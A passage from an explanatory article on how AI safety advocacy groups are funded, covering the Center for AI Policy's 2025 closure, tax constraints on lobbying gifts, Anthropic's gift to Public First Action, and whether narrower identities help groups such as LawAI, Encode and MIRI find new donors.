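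The Center for AI Policy also focused on catastrophic risk, but it ran out of money in 2025. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. According to a former employee, it persuaded three congressional offices to make safety-related changes to their draft bills.

The employee blames both the group and its funders. The group hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The employee also thought funders set too high a standard for advocacy and preferred research, which produces results sooner and seems less likely to backfire. By one rough estimate, advocacy received 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year.

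Tax rules also made it harder for the group to raise money. The group was a 501(c)(4), so gifts to it weren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity) couldn't give to it at all. Some of the new Anthropic wealth is already in donor-advised funds, so that money may be easier to use for research than for lobbying.

Some critics suspected that leading funders' ties to AI companies made them reluctant to pay for pressure on those companies. Others thought funders trusted the companies more than the group did. Neither explanation is complete, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the group several times, and several people familiar with AI safety funding told the former employee that the group's own shortcomings were mostly to blame. Funders' private assessments would help settle the question, but the funders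 have not published them.

It is also unclear whether the group's narrow focus hurt it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on present harms as well as catastrophic risks, has grown much larger. But it also hired people with more policymaking experience, so its wider scope may not be the reason.

Money for advocacy has since become easier to find, at least for some groups. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is about twice the earlier estimate for the whole field. But a group that relies on such a gift might find it awkward to campaign for a law the company opposes.

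### Would a narrower identity attract new donors?

Leicht suggests that safety groups could find more donors by becoming known for something narrower than AI safety, such as labour, security or one side of politics. Someone who would never fund a safety organisation might fund a conservative group that works on AI. The Center for AI Policy presented itself openly as a safety group, so its closure doesn't refute Leicht's suggestion.

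LawAI's European team receives money from the Astralis Foundation, which focuses partly on AI governance in Europe. According to Manifund, Astralis pools gifts from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. LawAI's European speciality seems to have given it access to a different group of donors from Coefficient Giving's, but these donors also want to make advanced AI safe.

Encode is a closer match, since it is known for organising young people. Even so, its known supporters include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund a lot of AI safety work. MIRI's new message about halting superintelligence attracted 195 new donors, but they gave about $685,000, or roughly one month of its planned spending.

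These cases suggest that a distinct identity can bring in some new money, but not that it ends a group's reliance on the usual safety funders. A better test would be a group that adopted a new identity and then won grants from, say, a labour foundation that had never supported AI safety. Such a foundation would probably expect results for workers, so the group might end up working on a second problem.
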